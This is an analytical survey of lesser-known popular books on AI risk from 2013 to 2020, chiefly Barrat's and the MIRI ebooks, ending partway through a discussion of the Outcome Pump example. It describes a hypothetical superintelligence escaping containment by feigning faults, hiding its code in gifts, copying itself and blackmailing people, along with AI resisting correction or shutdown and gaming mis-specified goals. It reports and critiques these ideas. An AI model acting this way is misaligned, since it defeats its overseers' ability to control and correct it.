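# Lesser-Known Popular Books on AI Risk, 2013 to 2020

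## The books and the argument they share

Between 2013 and 2020, several authors wrote books explaining to general readers why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might be dangerous. Three of those books became the usual references. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about machines far cleverer than people and, as Brundage put it in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), the risks they may pose to human civilization. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark asked what kind of future people should want once machines can redesign themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers build machines that stay unsure of what people want and so keep deferring to them.

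Seven other books covered much of the same ground. *Our Final Invention* (Barrat, 2013) profiled the people building advanced AI and the people who feared it. In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser (2013) gave his reasons for taking the danger seriously. *Smarter Than Us* (Armstrong, 2014) was an even shorter introduction. *The Technological Singularity* (Shanahan, 2015) compared possible futures without predicting one. *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) collected interviews with 23 researchers and entrepreneurs, and John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) collected 25 essays. *The AI Does Not Hate You* (Chivers, 2019) was about the community of people who worry about AI and whether they are right to.

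These seven books are lesser known only in comparison with the other three. Bostrom's book was on *The New York Times*'s list of best-selling science books within two months of its British publication, and Bill Gates recommended it. But Barrat's book was also praised in *The Washington Post* and *The New Yorker*.

| Author | Occupation | Book | Publisher | Date | Length | Format | Price at publication |
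|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | Executive director of MIRI | *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* | MIRI | April 2013 | 91 pages | Ebook | Pay what you want; $2.99 suggested |
| Barrat | Documentary filmmaker | *Our Final Invention* | Thomas Dunne Books | October 2013 | 336 pages | Hardback | $26.99 |
| Armstrong | Mathematician, research fellow at Oxford | *Smarter Than Us* | MIRI | February 2014 | 51 pages | Ebook | Pay what you want; $2.99 suggested |
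| Shanahan | Professor of cognitive robotics, Imperial College London | *The Technological Singularity* | MIT Press | August 2015 | 272 pages | Paperback | $15.95 |
| Ford | Author and futurist | *Architects of Intelligence* | Packt | November 2018 | 554 pages | Hardback and ebook | $19.99 (ebook, two months before publication) |
| John Brockman (editor) | Literary agent | *Possible Minds* | Penguin Press | February 2019 | 293 pages | Hardback | $28 |
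| Chivers | Science journalist | *The AI Does Not Hate You* | Weidenfeld & Nicolson | June 2019 | 304 pages | Hardback | Not listed |

Some of these prices are less certain than others. MIRI's launch announcement, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion ebook* (2013), confirms that buyers could name their own price, but the suggested $2.99 for both MIRI titles comes from undated download pages. Shanahan's $15.95 comes from a catalogue that took its data from Amazon. The lengths of the two ebooks are estimates from shops. Even so, the books clearly differ in scale. Readers could download Armstrong's 51 pages for free, while Ford's book is more than ten times as long.

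### The people behind the books

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described MIRI's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from machines that improve themselves. From 2006 to 2012 MIRI ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it then sold the conference and shifted from public outreach to mathematical research. MIRI therefore published the two ebooks just as it was turning away from public outreach.

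The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at Oxford University. Bostrom directed it and Armstrong worked there, although Armstrong wrote his book at MIRI's request. Chivers set out to describe the rationalist community, the people gathered around the website LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky also co-founded MIRI.

Members of that community had wanted something short to give newcomers. In the LessWrong discussion *Smarter than us is out*, one reader wished for introductions at 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 words. The reader called Armstrong's book the perfect short one, thought Bostrom's might serve as the long one, and said Muehlhauser's and Barrat's could fill the gap "to some extent".

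These ties affect how much weight to give to agreement between the books. Barrat interviewed Yudkowsky, and Muehlhauser, then running MIRI, wrote a blurb for Barrat's *Our Final Invention* that is still on the publisher's page for the book. When Barrat, Muehlhauser and Armstrong reach similar conclusions, they are largely passing on the reasoning of one small circle, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. Ford and Brockman drew on a much wider range of people.

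### What AI could do in 2013 and in 2019

The authors wrote while AI was changing quickly. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from Barrat's book, lists what neural networks did in 2013: recognize speech and handwriting, model financial markets, help to approve credit and control robots. A neural network is software made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. In 2012, graduate students of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto had used large neural networks to win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Ford dates the revolution in the field from that win.

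By 2018, when Ford conducted his interviews, neural networks could translate between languages, identify faces and help find cancer in medical images. The program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at Go, a board game far more complex than chess. Its successor AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and passed human ability within hours. Each system was still limited to a narrow kind of task, and a program that won at Go could not summarize a newspaper article. Writers in 2013 and 2014 had few such systems to cite and argued mostly from principle, while Ford and Brockman could ask people who had built the new systems what they expected next.

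### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. Ford calls this "human-level AI". One suggested route to AGI is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain's structure as software. Superintelligence means a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Barrat calls it ASI, for artificial superintelligence. The singularity in Shanahan's title is a looser notion. When his book appeared, Imperial College London described it as the point when AI, artificially enhanced biological minds, or both overtake human beings. Many writers add that history beyond that point is hard to foresee.

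An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would fall outside the definition if civilization later recovered.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In a passage Barrat reprints, Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones again, until human intelligence lay far behind.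 The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people had to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage usually leave out that condition.

Three years earlier, Good (1962) had described the start of the process more concretely. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then build one equal to a human baby for many times the cost, and one equal to a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

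The first step of the argument is sound, because a machine that beats people at everything will by definition beat them at designing machines. A runaway does not follow from the definition alone. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 per cent better than the last: ability then doubles about every seven generations, without limit. Now suppose the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, because the easy improvements come first. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. Good's passage contains nothing to decide between the two cases. Nor was he a reliable guide to dates. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes him as thinking it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. (Barrat found that Good changed his mind about the explosion late in life.)

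Good said little about what such a machine would do. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, took up that question in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He called these tendencies drives, now usually known as instrumental drives. They are aims, such as survival and gaining resources, that would help a machine reach almost any final goal. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. As he pointed out in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), the robot cannot play chess if it is switched off, so it should try to avoid being switched off, even without any fear of death.

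In the 2008 paper, Omohundro derives the drives in order. A system that pursues a goal does better if it understands and improves its own workings. While improving itself, it has reason to make its goals explicit as a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how well it serves those goals. It then has reason to guard that function against change, since a later version with other goals would stop working towards the present ones. The next drive is self-protection, followed by acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He allows for some exceptional systems that would want to rewrite their own utility functions.

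Omohundro recalled that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the chess example, while adults in his audiences stood up red in the face to dispute it. The argument describes what an agent that consistently pursues goals would have reason to do. Experiments are needed to determine whether the machines engineers build behave this way.

The value specification problem is the difficulty of stating what people want precisely enough that a machine pursuing the stated goal does what they meant. If a hospital tells a machine to minimize the waiting times in its records, for example, the machine could comply by not recording the patients who wait longest. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm considered the natural remedy of giving a machine human wishes as its goals before it becomes too powerful to control. They objected that people find it hard to specify what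 they want, and used moral philosophy to show how hard it is.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, these ideas make the argument that all seven books present, test or dispute.

1. AGI is possible. Barrat's ground for this is that a computer can carry out anything that can be written as a series of instructions. If the processes of the brain can be written that way, a computer can think.
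2. AGI could be followed by superintelligence. Good's reasoning is the usual support, though faster hardware or larger numbers of machines might have the same effect without an explosion.
3. A machine's goals need not be human ones. People mostly know minds from other people, whose brains look alike even under a microscope, and they read human traits into machines too easily. Bostrom gives the example of someone who remarks that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate.
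4. Most goals make survival and resources useful. These are Omohundro's drives.
5. A machine with slightly wrong goals could therefore be catastrophic, because it would resist correction and would be better at resisting than people are at correcting.

The last step assumes that intelligence brings power. Armstrong (2014) defended this assumption in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet humans number several billion and have industry, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand. The comparison shows that a modest difference in brains can accompany an enormous difference in control over the world. It is weaker evidence about a single machine that starts out inside a human economy and depends on people for its electricity.

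The five steps are worded cautiously. A reader can accept all of them and still think the danger remote, because "possible" and "could" give no probability or date. The fourth step also includes Omohundro's own exception, that designers might counteract the drives. The conclusion becomes alarming only with further claims about how soon AGI will come, how quickly superintelligence will follow, and how likely designers are to get the goals right. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) took a position on the first two in *Intelligence Explosion*. They saw a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it came, a good chance that an intelligence explosion would then produce vastly superhuman AI. They thought an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

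The seven books differ in emphasis. Barrat stresses the drives, and Kirkus Reviews (2013) took from his book that a superintelligence would probably defer to human interests no more than humans deferred to mice or bison. Muehlhauser stresses the arrival of superhuman machines and states as fact that they will come "sometime this century". Armstrong stresses the power that intelligence brings and the difficulty of telling a machine what to do with it.

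Shanahan thinks AGI is possible but difficult, and that the next step could be very rapid. He leaves open whether the resulting mind would resemble a human one. Ford treats the whole argument as an open question and calls loss of control a "much more futuristic and speculative danger" than hacking or biased software. His interviewees disagreed even about when the first step would happen. Ray Kurzweil guessed 2029 for human-level AI, and Rodney Brooks guessed 2200. Brockman's essayists also disagree. Some warn of machines that develop a drive for self-preservation, but many more are struck by how limited AI still was. Chivers follows the argument from end to end and asks why the people who believe it might be right and why they might be wrong.

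## James Barrat: extinction is the likely result

The five-step argument concludes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but James Barrat went further. In the opening chapter of *Our Final Invention*, he wrote that AI could drive humanity to extinction and that this was "not just possible, but likely" unless people began to prepare very carefully. His prediction assumed that companies and governments would carry on as they were in 2013.

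### How a filmmaker came to write it

Barrat had made documentaries for about 20 years. *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013) lists films on cave diving, the tomb of Herod the Great and the lost treasures of Afghanistan. In 2000 he was working on a television film about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the story of a spaceship whose computer turns on its crew. He explained in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?* that he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel, for the project.

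Kurzweil and Brooks were relaxed about sharing the planet with intelligent machines. In an account that Science Book a Day (2013) took from Barrat's website, Kurzweil told Barrat that the robots would not be like invading aliens, because people would have made them. Clarke thought it was only a matter of time before machines dominated mankind. He reasoned that people steer the future because they are the cleverest creatures on the planet, and that cleverer machines would steer it instead. Barrat, who had been an optimist until then, began asking AI researchers what could go wrong.

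Barrat spoke to Yudkowsky, to Kurzweil again and to Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI. According to a review in *Reason*, which Barrat's publisher quotes, he talked to all the significant American players in the effort to build self-improving AGI. In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he said he wrote a book because a good discussion of AI contains too much information for a film. He also blamed films for the public's calm, saying audiences had watched people defeat robots so often that they assumed the danger was under control.

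### The Busy Child

The book opens with a machine its makers call the Busy Child. It runs at 36.8 petaflops (million billion calculations a second), which Barrat puts at roughly twice the speed of a human brain. The machine is rewriting the part of its program that governs learning, problem solving and decisions. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 percent more intelligent. It has collected a huge store of human knowledge from the internet, but its makers, expecting an intelligence explosion, have since disconnected it from all other computers. It passes human level, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person.

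Barrat uses Omohundro's drives to predict what such a machine would do. A passage from the book in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes* lists four of them: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Together they give the Busy Child a reason to escape its sealed room. By this stage, its makers may wish they had programmed it to be friendly, but it would probably resist the change.

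To show how unequal the contest would be, Barrat asks the reader to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice. The prisoner can talk to the mice, and might offer them a recipe for cheese torte, then mountains of mouse money, then longer lives. The cleverest mice probably worry about dangerous new technologies already, so the prisoner could offer to handle those for them. The most tempting offer is to protect the mice from their rivals, the cats, who are no doubt building a superintelligence of their own. The mice have no way to check any of these promises.

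The machine would also have methods other than bargaining. It could copy itself, have the copies rehearse the escape hundreds of times, and use whichever plans worked best. It might make threats. It might pretend to have broken down so that an engineer would plug it into a laptop to find the fault. It might hide its own source code in software it offers its makers as a gift. The makers would have to resist every attempt, because a single success would be enough for the machine to escape.

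Once outside, it would hide copies of itself in cloud computing centres and seize control of power, water, fuel and communications. It could then blackmail people into building whatever it needed, but Barrat thinks it would more probably turn to nanotechnology, engineering on the scale of atoms. It would persuade people to build molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that rearrange atoms and copy themselves. The assemblers would convert the matter around them into material for the machine's own projects, and their waste heat would burn up the biosphere. Barrat compares the machine, which would do this without hating anyone, to people who plough up the dens of field mice without hating or consulting them.

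Barrat also discusses the safeguard most readers probably know, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The laws require a robot not to harm people, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. In Asimov's story "Runaround", engineers on Mercury (Barrat writes Mars) send a robot on an errand that endangers it. The robot gets stuck between obeying and protecting itself, and walks in circles until the engineers risk their lives to break the deadlock. Barrat objects that words such as "injure" and "human being" are too vague to program, which is the value specification problem again.

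The mouse story is persuasive partly because a human prisoner already wants to be free. A machine would need some reason to want that, and only Omohundro's drives supply one. Barrat is also inconsistent about how much anyone can foresee. He writes that any behaviour people can imagine for a superintelligence is potentially as true as any other. If so, he could not call extinction likely. His best defence is to separate the machine's aims from its methods. An amateur playing a chess champion can predict the result but not the champion's moves. Similarly, Barrat could say that nobody will foresee how the machine would gain resources, but still expect it to try. His claim that extinction is likely would then depend almost entirely on whether the drives are real.

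He also stretches the drive for self-preservation beyond the chess robot example. He suggests that a machine with resources to spare might remove threats that would not appear for a thousand years, and that people would always count as a possible threat. In this version the machine kills people on purpose, though still without malice. This would happen only if the machine acted on very remote risks and killing people were easier than guarding against them, and Barrat gives little reason to expect both.

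### The replicator figures

Barrat writes that if each assembler took a minute and a half to copy itself, there would be more than 68 billion after ten hours, and near the end of two days they would outweigh the Earth. These figures are inconsistent. One assembler becomes 68 billion after 36 doublings (2^36 is about 68.7 billion), which would take 54 minutes at 90 seconds each. Ten hours would allow 400 doublings and produce a number 121 digits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

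The totals almost certainly come from *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced many readers to nanotechnology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the passage. In *Engines of Creation*, K. Eric Drexler assumed a replicator of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms per second and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36 of these periods, and Drexler gave the total at the end as over 68 billion.

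| Time per copy | Doublings in ten hours | Time to reach 68 billion | Time to outweigh the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds (Barrat) | 400 | 54 minutes | About 3.5 hours |
| 1,000 seconds (Drexler) | 36 | 10 hours | About 38 hours |

The last column assumes that Drexler's billion atoms are mostly carbon, so the replicators match the Earth's mass after about 138 doublings. Barrat's two totals are consistent with Drexler's copying time but not with the copying time Barrat gives.

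A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, since Drexler described 1,000 seconds as a bit over fifteen minutes, and a minute and a half is a tenth of fifteen minutes. Another possible source is Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). Barrat also uses the word "ecophagy", meaning eating the environment, for what the assemblers do, and steve.blog's *just what we need* quotes the paper's conclusion that such replicators would need at least about 100 seconds to copy themselves. The shared word and similar figure do not prove that Barrat took the number from the paper. He revised other figures in the chapter, but not the replicator calculation. In the extract released before publication, for example, the Busy Child solves problems billions or even trillions of times faster than a person, which Barrat lowered to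 millions or even billions in the printed text.

The mistake does not weaken his argument, since on his own assumption the assemblers would spread faster than he says. But it suggests that readers should check his technical details. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013) notes that he credits the second law of thermodynamics to Newton, and also concludes that his errors do not undermine his argument.

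Freitas's paper raises a more serious difficulty. He concluded that replicators copying themselves at top speed would give off heat that people could detect immediately, in time to stop them before they did significant damage. Barrat mentions the heat only as what kills everyone. He could answer that a superintelligence already in control of power and communications would prevent any response. But then the machine would have won before it built an assembler, so the nanotechnology would make the scenario more frightening but add little to the argument.

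### What Good came to think

The Busy Child story describes an intelligence explosion, so Barrat looked for the origin of that idea. He drove to Blacksburg, Virginia, where I. J. Good had taught statistics from 1967 and had recently died at 92. Barrat traces the idea to 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognize simple visual patterns. Good thought such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Within two years he was giving the talks that became his 1965 paper.

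Barrat considers together two statements in Good's paper that writers who quote it usually leave out: the opening claim about human survival and the closing condition that the machine be docile. Good thought that the nuclear arms race, pollution and war were too much for human minds alone, so he wanted better minds quickly. He also knew that the machine might escape control, but he relied on the machine itself to tell people how to control it. Good did not resolve the circularity in this, which is that a machine that truthfully explains how to control it is already under control in the way that matters most.

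Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about 30 years, told Barrat that Good had later changed his mind. On the last day of Barrat's visit, she remembered when he had done so. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association, gave Good an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. In it he recalled his sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He called people lemmings and thought international competition would keep them from preventing a machine takeover.

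Barrat read this in his parked car and was stunned. He wrote that he and Good, who had invented the idea of the intelligence explosion, now both believed it would end badly. This is Barrat's best historical discovery, but it is weak evidence about AI, because Good offered only a suspicion, in a few playful lines at the age of 82, and did no new work to support it. The one reason Good gave was competition between countries, which Barrat also relies on heavily.

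### Kurzweil and the race

Kurzweil answers such fears by predicting that people will merge with the machines. He expects that implants will make human brains faster and that people will later move their minds into computers, so superintelligence will be partly human and therefore, in theory, safe. Barrat objected that humans are not reliably safe either. Nobody knows what a large increase in intelligence would do to a person's ethics. People also have a biological basis for aggression, which machines lack, and superintelligence might multiply it. These objections show that merging doesn't guarantee safety, but not that it is as dangerous as the Busy Child, since a mind that began as a person would at least start out with human wishes.

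Barrat doubted that anyone would hold off on building human-level AI. He told Smithsonian magazine that a machine with the abilities of a human brain at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative commodity in history. A buyer could set thousands of PhD-quality minds to work around the clock on cancer research or weapons. He named Google, IBM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among those who wanted such a machine. He also said that 56 countries were developing battlefield robots.

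Barrat borrowed a comparison from Vernor Vinge to explain why rivals would not hold back. In the Cold War, knowing that the other side could destroy them kept both sides at peace. Developers of superintelligence work in secret, so nobody knows who is ahead and everyone assumes that someone else is. They therefore keep racing, even though the winner would only be the first to face the Busy Child.

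Barrat thought his own contribution was pointing out that people would misuse AI long before it reached human level. His main example was the NSA, whose mass collection of phone and email records would have been useless without software to search them. Another was Stuxnet, a computer worm built to sabotage industrial machinery, which he said had cut the cost of a terrorist attack on the American power grid to about a million dollars. In both cases the software did what its users wanted, so the examples support his fear of the people and agencies racing to build AI but are not evidence that a machine would act against its makers.

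### Half a chapter on solutions

Seth Baum, who had surveyed AGI researchers in 2009, reviewed Barrat's book for *Scientific American*'s blog network. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He praised the book as a rich introduction and a counterweight to Kurzweil, whose tone he called dangerously optimistic. He mainly complained that he could find only about half a chapter on what anyone could do.

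In interviews Barrat proposed a meeting like the one that genetic researchers held at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, when they suspended some experiments and agreed on safety rules. He also wanted a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would work in partnership with companies. He took the idea of "scaffolding" from Omohundro, in which engineers build an AI that they can prove safe, use it to help build a more capable one that is also provably safe, and so on. He hoped that an informed public would push companies and governments towards openness.

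Barrat can fairly say that nobody had a solution in 2013, and that people can warn of a danger before they know how to prevent it. He told *Smithsonian* himself that he had left the question of solutions unanswered. The harder problem is that his account of the danger undercuts his remedies. The Asilomar scientists were willing to stop and talk, whereas Barrat expected that Google and IBM would refuse to share their secrets and that the Pentagon would not open its laboratories to China. Scaffolding needs systems that engineers can prove safe, yet he argued that neural networks can never be verifiably safe because nobody understands what happens inside them. If neural networks turned out to be the way to AGI, scaffolding as he described it could not work.

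Baum was more hopeful than Barrat about restraint, because destroying humanity is in nobody's interest. He suggested starting modestly with a ban on high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. He was also less certain that AI would transform the world at all. But he thought a major AI event was much more probable than a major asteroid impact, and since NASA and others already take asteroids seriously, he argued that the risk from AI should get much more attention. His argument is a good case for preparing even if extinction is not likely.

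### Why the experts disagree

Most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, as Baum acknowledged. Barrat said this was because some thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about, and many had DARPA contracts and did not want to raise questions that seemed political. Others, he said, suffered from normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual even as a disaster unfolds. He also told Science Book a Day that the researchers he had interviewed were behind the book.

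Peter McCluskey objected to this treatment of disagreement when he reviewed Barrat's book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in February 2014. He found Barrat not curious enough about why people who claim expertise in AI disagree, and too quick to blame poor thinking. In McCluskey's experience, a critic who ignores one step of the argument has often considered and rejected another step, and concluded that the ignored one no longer matters.

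McCluskey thought the book's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. Barrat also said little about a machine that takes years to pass human ability, in which case people would have time to notice mistakes and rival machines might keep one another in check. McCluskey also asked whether someone who puts the chance of a machine conquering the world at 1 per cent should worry. Barrat seemed interested only in readers who could be convinced of near-certain doom.

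McCluskey also questioned Barrat's assumption that a machine would pursue its instructions in the narrowest sense. He could imagine this happening, for instance if the easiest way to program a chess machine is to define winning by the rules of the game. But he could also imagine that software clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to work out what its makers had meant. (Understanding what they meant would not by itself give it a reason to comply.) He found Barrat's historical comparisons thin as well. Barrat's only example of an advanced group meeting a less advanced one was Europeans arriving in the Americas. McCluskey suggested Japan's contact with the West after centuries of isolation, or the bacteria that became a permanent and useful part of our cells.

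McCluskey caught Barrat in a plain error of reasoning. Peter Norvig of Google had denied that the company had an AGI project, but Barrat concluded that it must have one because Google would find AGI desirable. McCluskey thought the obvious explanation was that Google did not yet believe it had the skill to build AGI. Soon after the book appeared, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that was trying to build general AI. Barrat was right that Google wanted AGI, but his evidence did not show that it had a secret project.

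Barrat does not justify calling extinction "likely", though a good deal else can be excused because he was writing for people who had heard only good news about AI. A short, clear warning arguably serves them better than a survey of every dispute. But suppose five things must all happen for the Busy Child story to come true: people build AGI, it improves itself quickly, its goals leave people out, it escapes, and nobody stops it. If each has an 80 per cent chance once the ones before it have happened, the chance of all five is about 33 per cent. To get above 50 per cent, each needs a chance of about 87 per cent. Other routes to disaster would raise the overall chance, but informed people doubted several of these steps, and Barrat needed to show why they were wrong.

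### What he held later

By 2017 Barrat was more worried. While he was writing the book, Goertzel had told him that AI needed a technical breakthrough. Barrat now thought that breakthrough was probably deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He told Mountain Beltway that he expected AGI in about 2030, perhaps as early as 2025. He had adopted the timetable of Kurzweil, the optimist he had set out to answer. He expected superintelligence to follow almost immediately. He still hoped that informed citizens would force companies to put safety ahead of profit.

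*Our Final Invention*, which Elon Musk had once recommended, had no British edition until July 2023, when, The Bookseller reported, Quercus rushed one out with a new preface updating the book. In its description of Barrat, the publisher claims that he had predicted much of the "intelligence explosion" then under way. This stretches the term, because the chatbots that had caught the public's attention had not rewritten themselves as the Busy Child does; human engineers had built them with more data and computing power. But Barrat had been right that AI would become a mainstream worry and that companies would race to build it.

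Barrat's next book, *The intelligence explosion* (Barrat, 2025), came out in September 2025. It begins with the generative AI behind chatbots and image makers, which he describes as error-prone and impossible to interpret fully. It then has three chapters on the explosion itself and one on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI pursue what people want. His complaint about black boxes, which in 2013 concerned one promising technique, is now central and applies to the main products of the largest technology companies. He says these companies have "chained themselves" to systems they cannot fully control or understand. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Intelligence Explosion*, he sees competition as what drives them, as he did in 2013.

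Barrat has become more pessimistic. His *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the new book, still recommends clear standards and precautions as the way to keep control. But the Publishers Weekly review of *The Intelligence Explosion* quotes him as offering some hope "but not much" and saying he does not "think we're going to make it". The reviewer found the book more frightening than convincing, with little in it from people who disagree. McCluskey made a similar criticism of the first book.

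## The MIRI ebooks: we cannot yet say what we want from a machine

Barrat touched on the value specification problem when he rejected Asimov's laws of robotics as too vague to program. Stuart Armstrong and Luke Muehlhauser focused on it in their ebooks for MIRI. Both concluded that nobody yet knows how to tell a very powerful machine what people want without risking disaster. They argued that such a machine would be dangerous even if it never rebelled, because it would carry out its orders exactly.

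### Why a research institute published ebooks

*Facing the Intelligence Explosion* began as a series of online posts, first titled *Facing the Singularity*, which MIRI turned into an ebook in 2013. MIRI commissioned Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* as a short book, then put the full text online for free while also selling it. Both ebooks were pay-what-you-want and came as EPUB, MOBI and PDF files. When a LessWrong reader asked why MIRI charged for what was essentially promotional material, another replied that politicians also charge for their autobiographies. The proceeds of Armstrong's book went to MIRI's research, and its Creative Commons licence let anyone copy it for non-commercial purposes.

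MIRI did not at first plan a paper edition. Readers told Muehlhauser that paper looks more credible, and one who had published her own books offered to help. He replied that his staff had more valuable things to do and that the paperback was about the 20th most important decision he would make that week. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was also due later that year, in hardback from Oxford University Press. An ebook gave supporters something short to hand to newcomers without MIRI having to arrange a printed edition. A paperback of Armstrong's book did eventually appear, dated 1 May 2014.

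MIRI published two other ebooks in these years, neither of them an introduction. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, most of it from a blog in 2008, about whether a single AI could quickly outgrow the rest of the world. *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) contains more than 300 of Yudkowsky's essays, mostly about how to think clearly. Ben Goertzel (2015), the AGI developer whom Barrat interviewed, compared the latter with Bostrom's book in an article also called *Superintelligence*. He found that nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas had appeared in Yudkowsky's writing earlier or at the same time.

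### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's thesis, quoted in Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, is that human-level AIs are plausible and could become extremely powerful, that programming them safely means solving many problems in ethics and mathematics, and that present expertise is "far from adequate for the task".

Armstrong opens with a short story in which a Terminator, the killer robot of the films, takes on an AI that is only software. In the second chapter, he explains why people fear the wrong one. The Terminator is tall, strong and aggressive, like the lions and bears that frightened early humans on the savanna. But people beat bears long ago by being cleverer, and Armstrong sees the robot as just "an armed and armored bear". He thinks people should instead fear an opponent that is cleverer than they are.

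In the third chapter, Armstrong defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This lets him avoid arguing about whether a machine could be conscious or have feelings. He does not say when a machine with this ability will arrive, because he has studied past predictions and found them unreliable.

In the fourth chapter, Armstrong argues that an AI with superhuman ability in any one of three areas (social skills, technological development and economics) would probably come to dominate the world. He also thinks AI would not stay at human level for long. In his magazine version of the argument, he cites as evidence that nobody now races a pocket calculator at long division, and that chess matches between people and computers stopped being interesting years ago. An AI could also copy itself, train each copy in a different skill, and run them as a committee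 that included an Edison, a Plato and a Napoleon.

Chess and long division are weak evidence about social ability. Both have exact rules and a clear result, so a computer can practise or calculate at full speed and check whether it has succeeded. A machine learning to persuade a parliament would get far fewer attempts, and the results would be slower and less clear. Armstrong also concedes that "AI-empowered humans" might come to dominate the world instead of AIs. Readers could accept everything in the fourth chapter and still conclude that the danger comes from the people who own the machines.

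His answer begins in the fifth chapter, where he compares programming to talking to an alien mind. Human brains evolved to understand other humans, and people constantly make mistakes when they have to be as exact as a computer requires. Even the best software, he writes, has about one error in every ten thousand lines. Most errors make a program crash or misbehave obviously. Armstrong worries more about an error in the goal itself, because the rest of the machine would then work well toward the wrong goal.

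In an article that TechCentral reprinted in August 2014, he gave the example of a spam filter that becomes intelligent and powerful. Its task is to reduce the number of spam messages people receive, which it could do by killing the spammers, shutting down the internet, or killing everyone. An AI told to increase human happiness, as measured by surveys, might publicly execute anyone who reported being unhappy. People asked to "filter out the spam" understand without being told that they shouldn't kill everyone in the world.

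This has already happened on a small scale. In 2022, Quanta Magazine described a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop hitting the furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper touched something, so it learned to drive backwards. The programmer could try again, but Armstrong thinks people could not do so with a machine more powerful than they are.

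### The mother in the burning building

The sixth chapter of *Smarter Than Us* is about how complex and fragile human values are. Muehlhauser had written about this a year earlier in *Value is Complex and Fragile*, part of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, with a fuller example taken from Yudkowsky. In the example, the reader is in a wheelchair outside a burning building. Their mother is inside, and they have a device called an Outcome Pump. The device has no mind and makes whatever outcome its user describes more probable. It also has a button that rewinds time if the user regrets the result.

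| What the user asks for | What happens |
|---|---|
| Get my mother out of the building | The gas main explodes and throws her body clear |
| The same, without blowing up the building | She falls from a window and breaks her neck |
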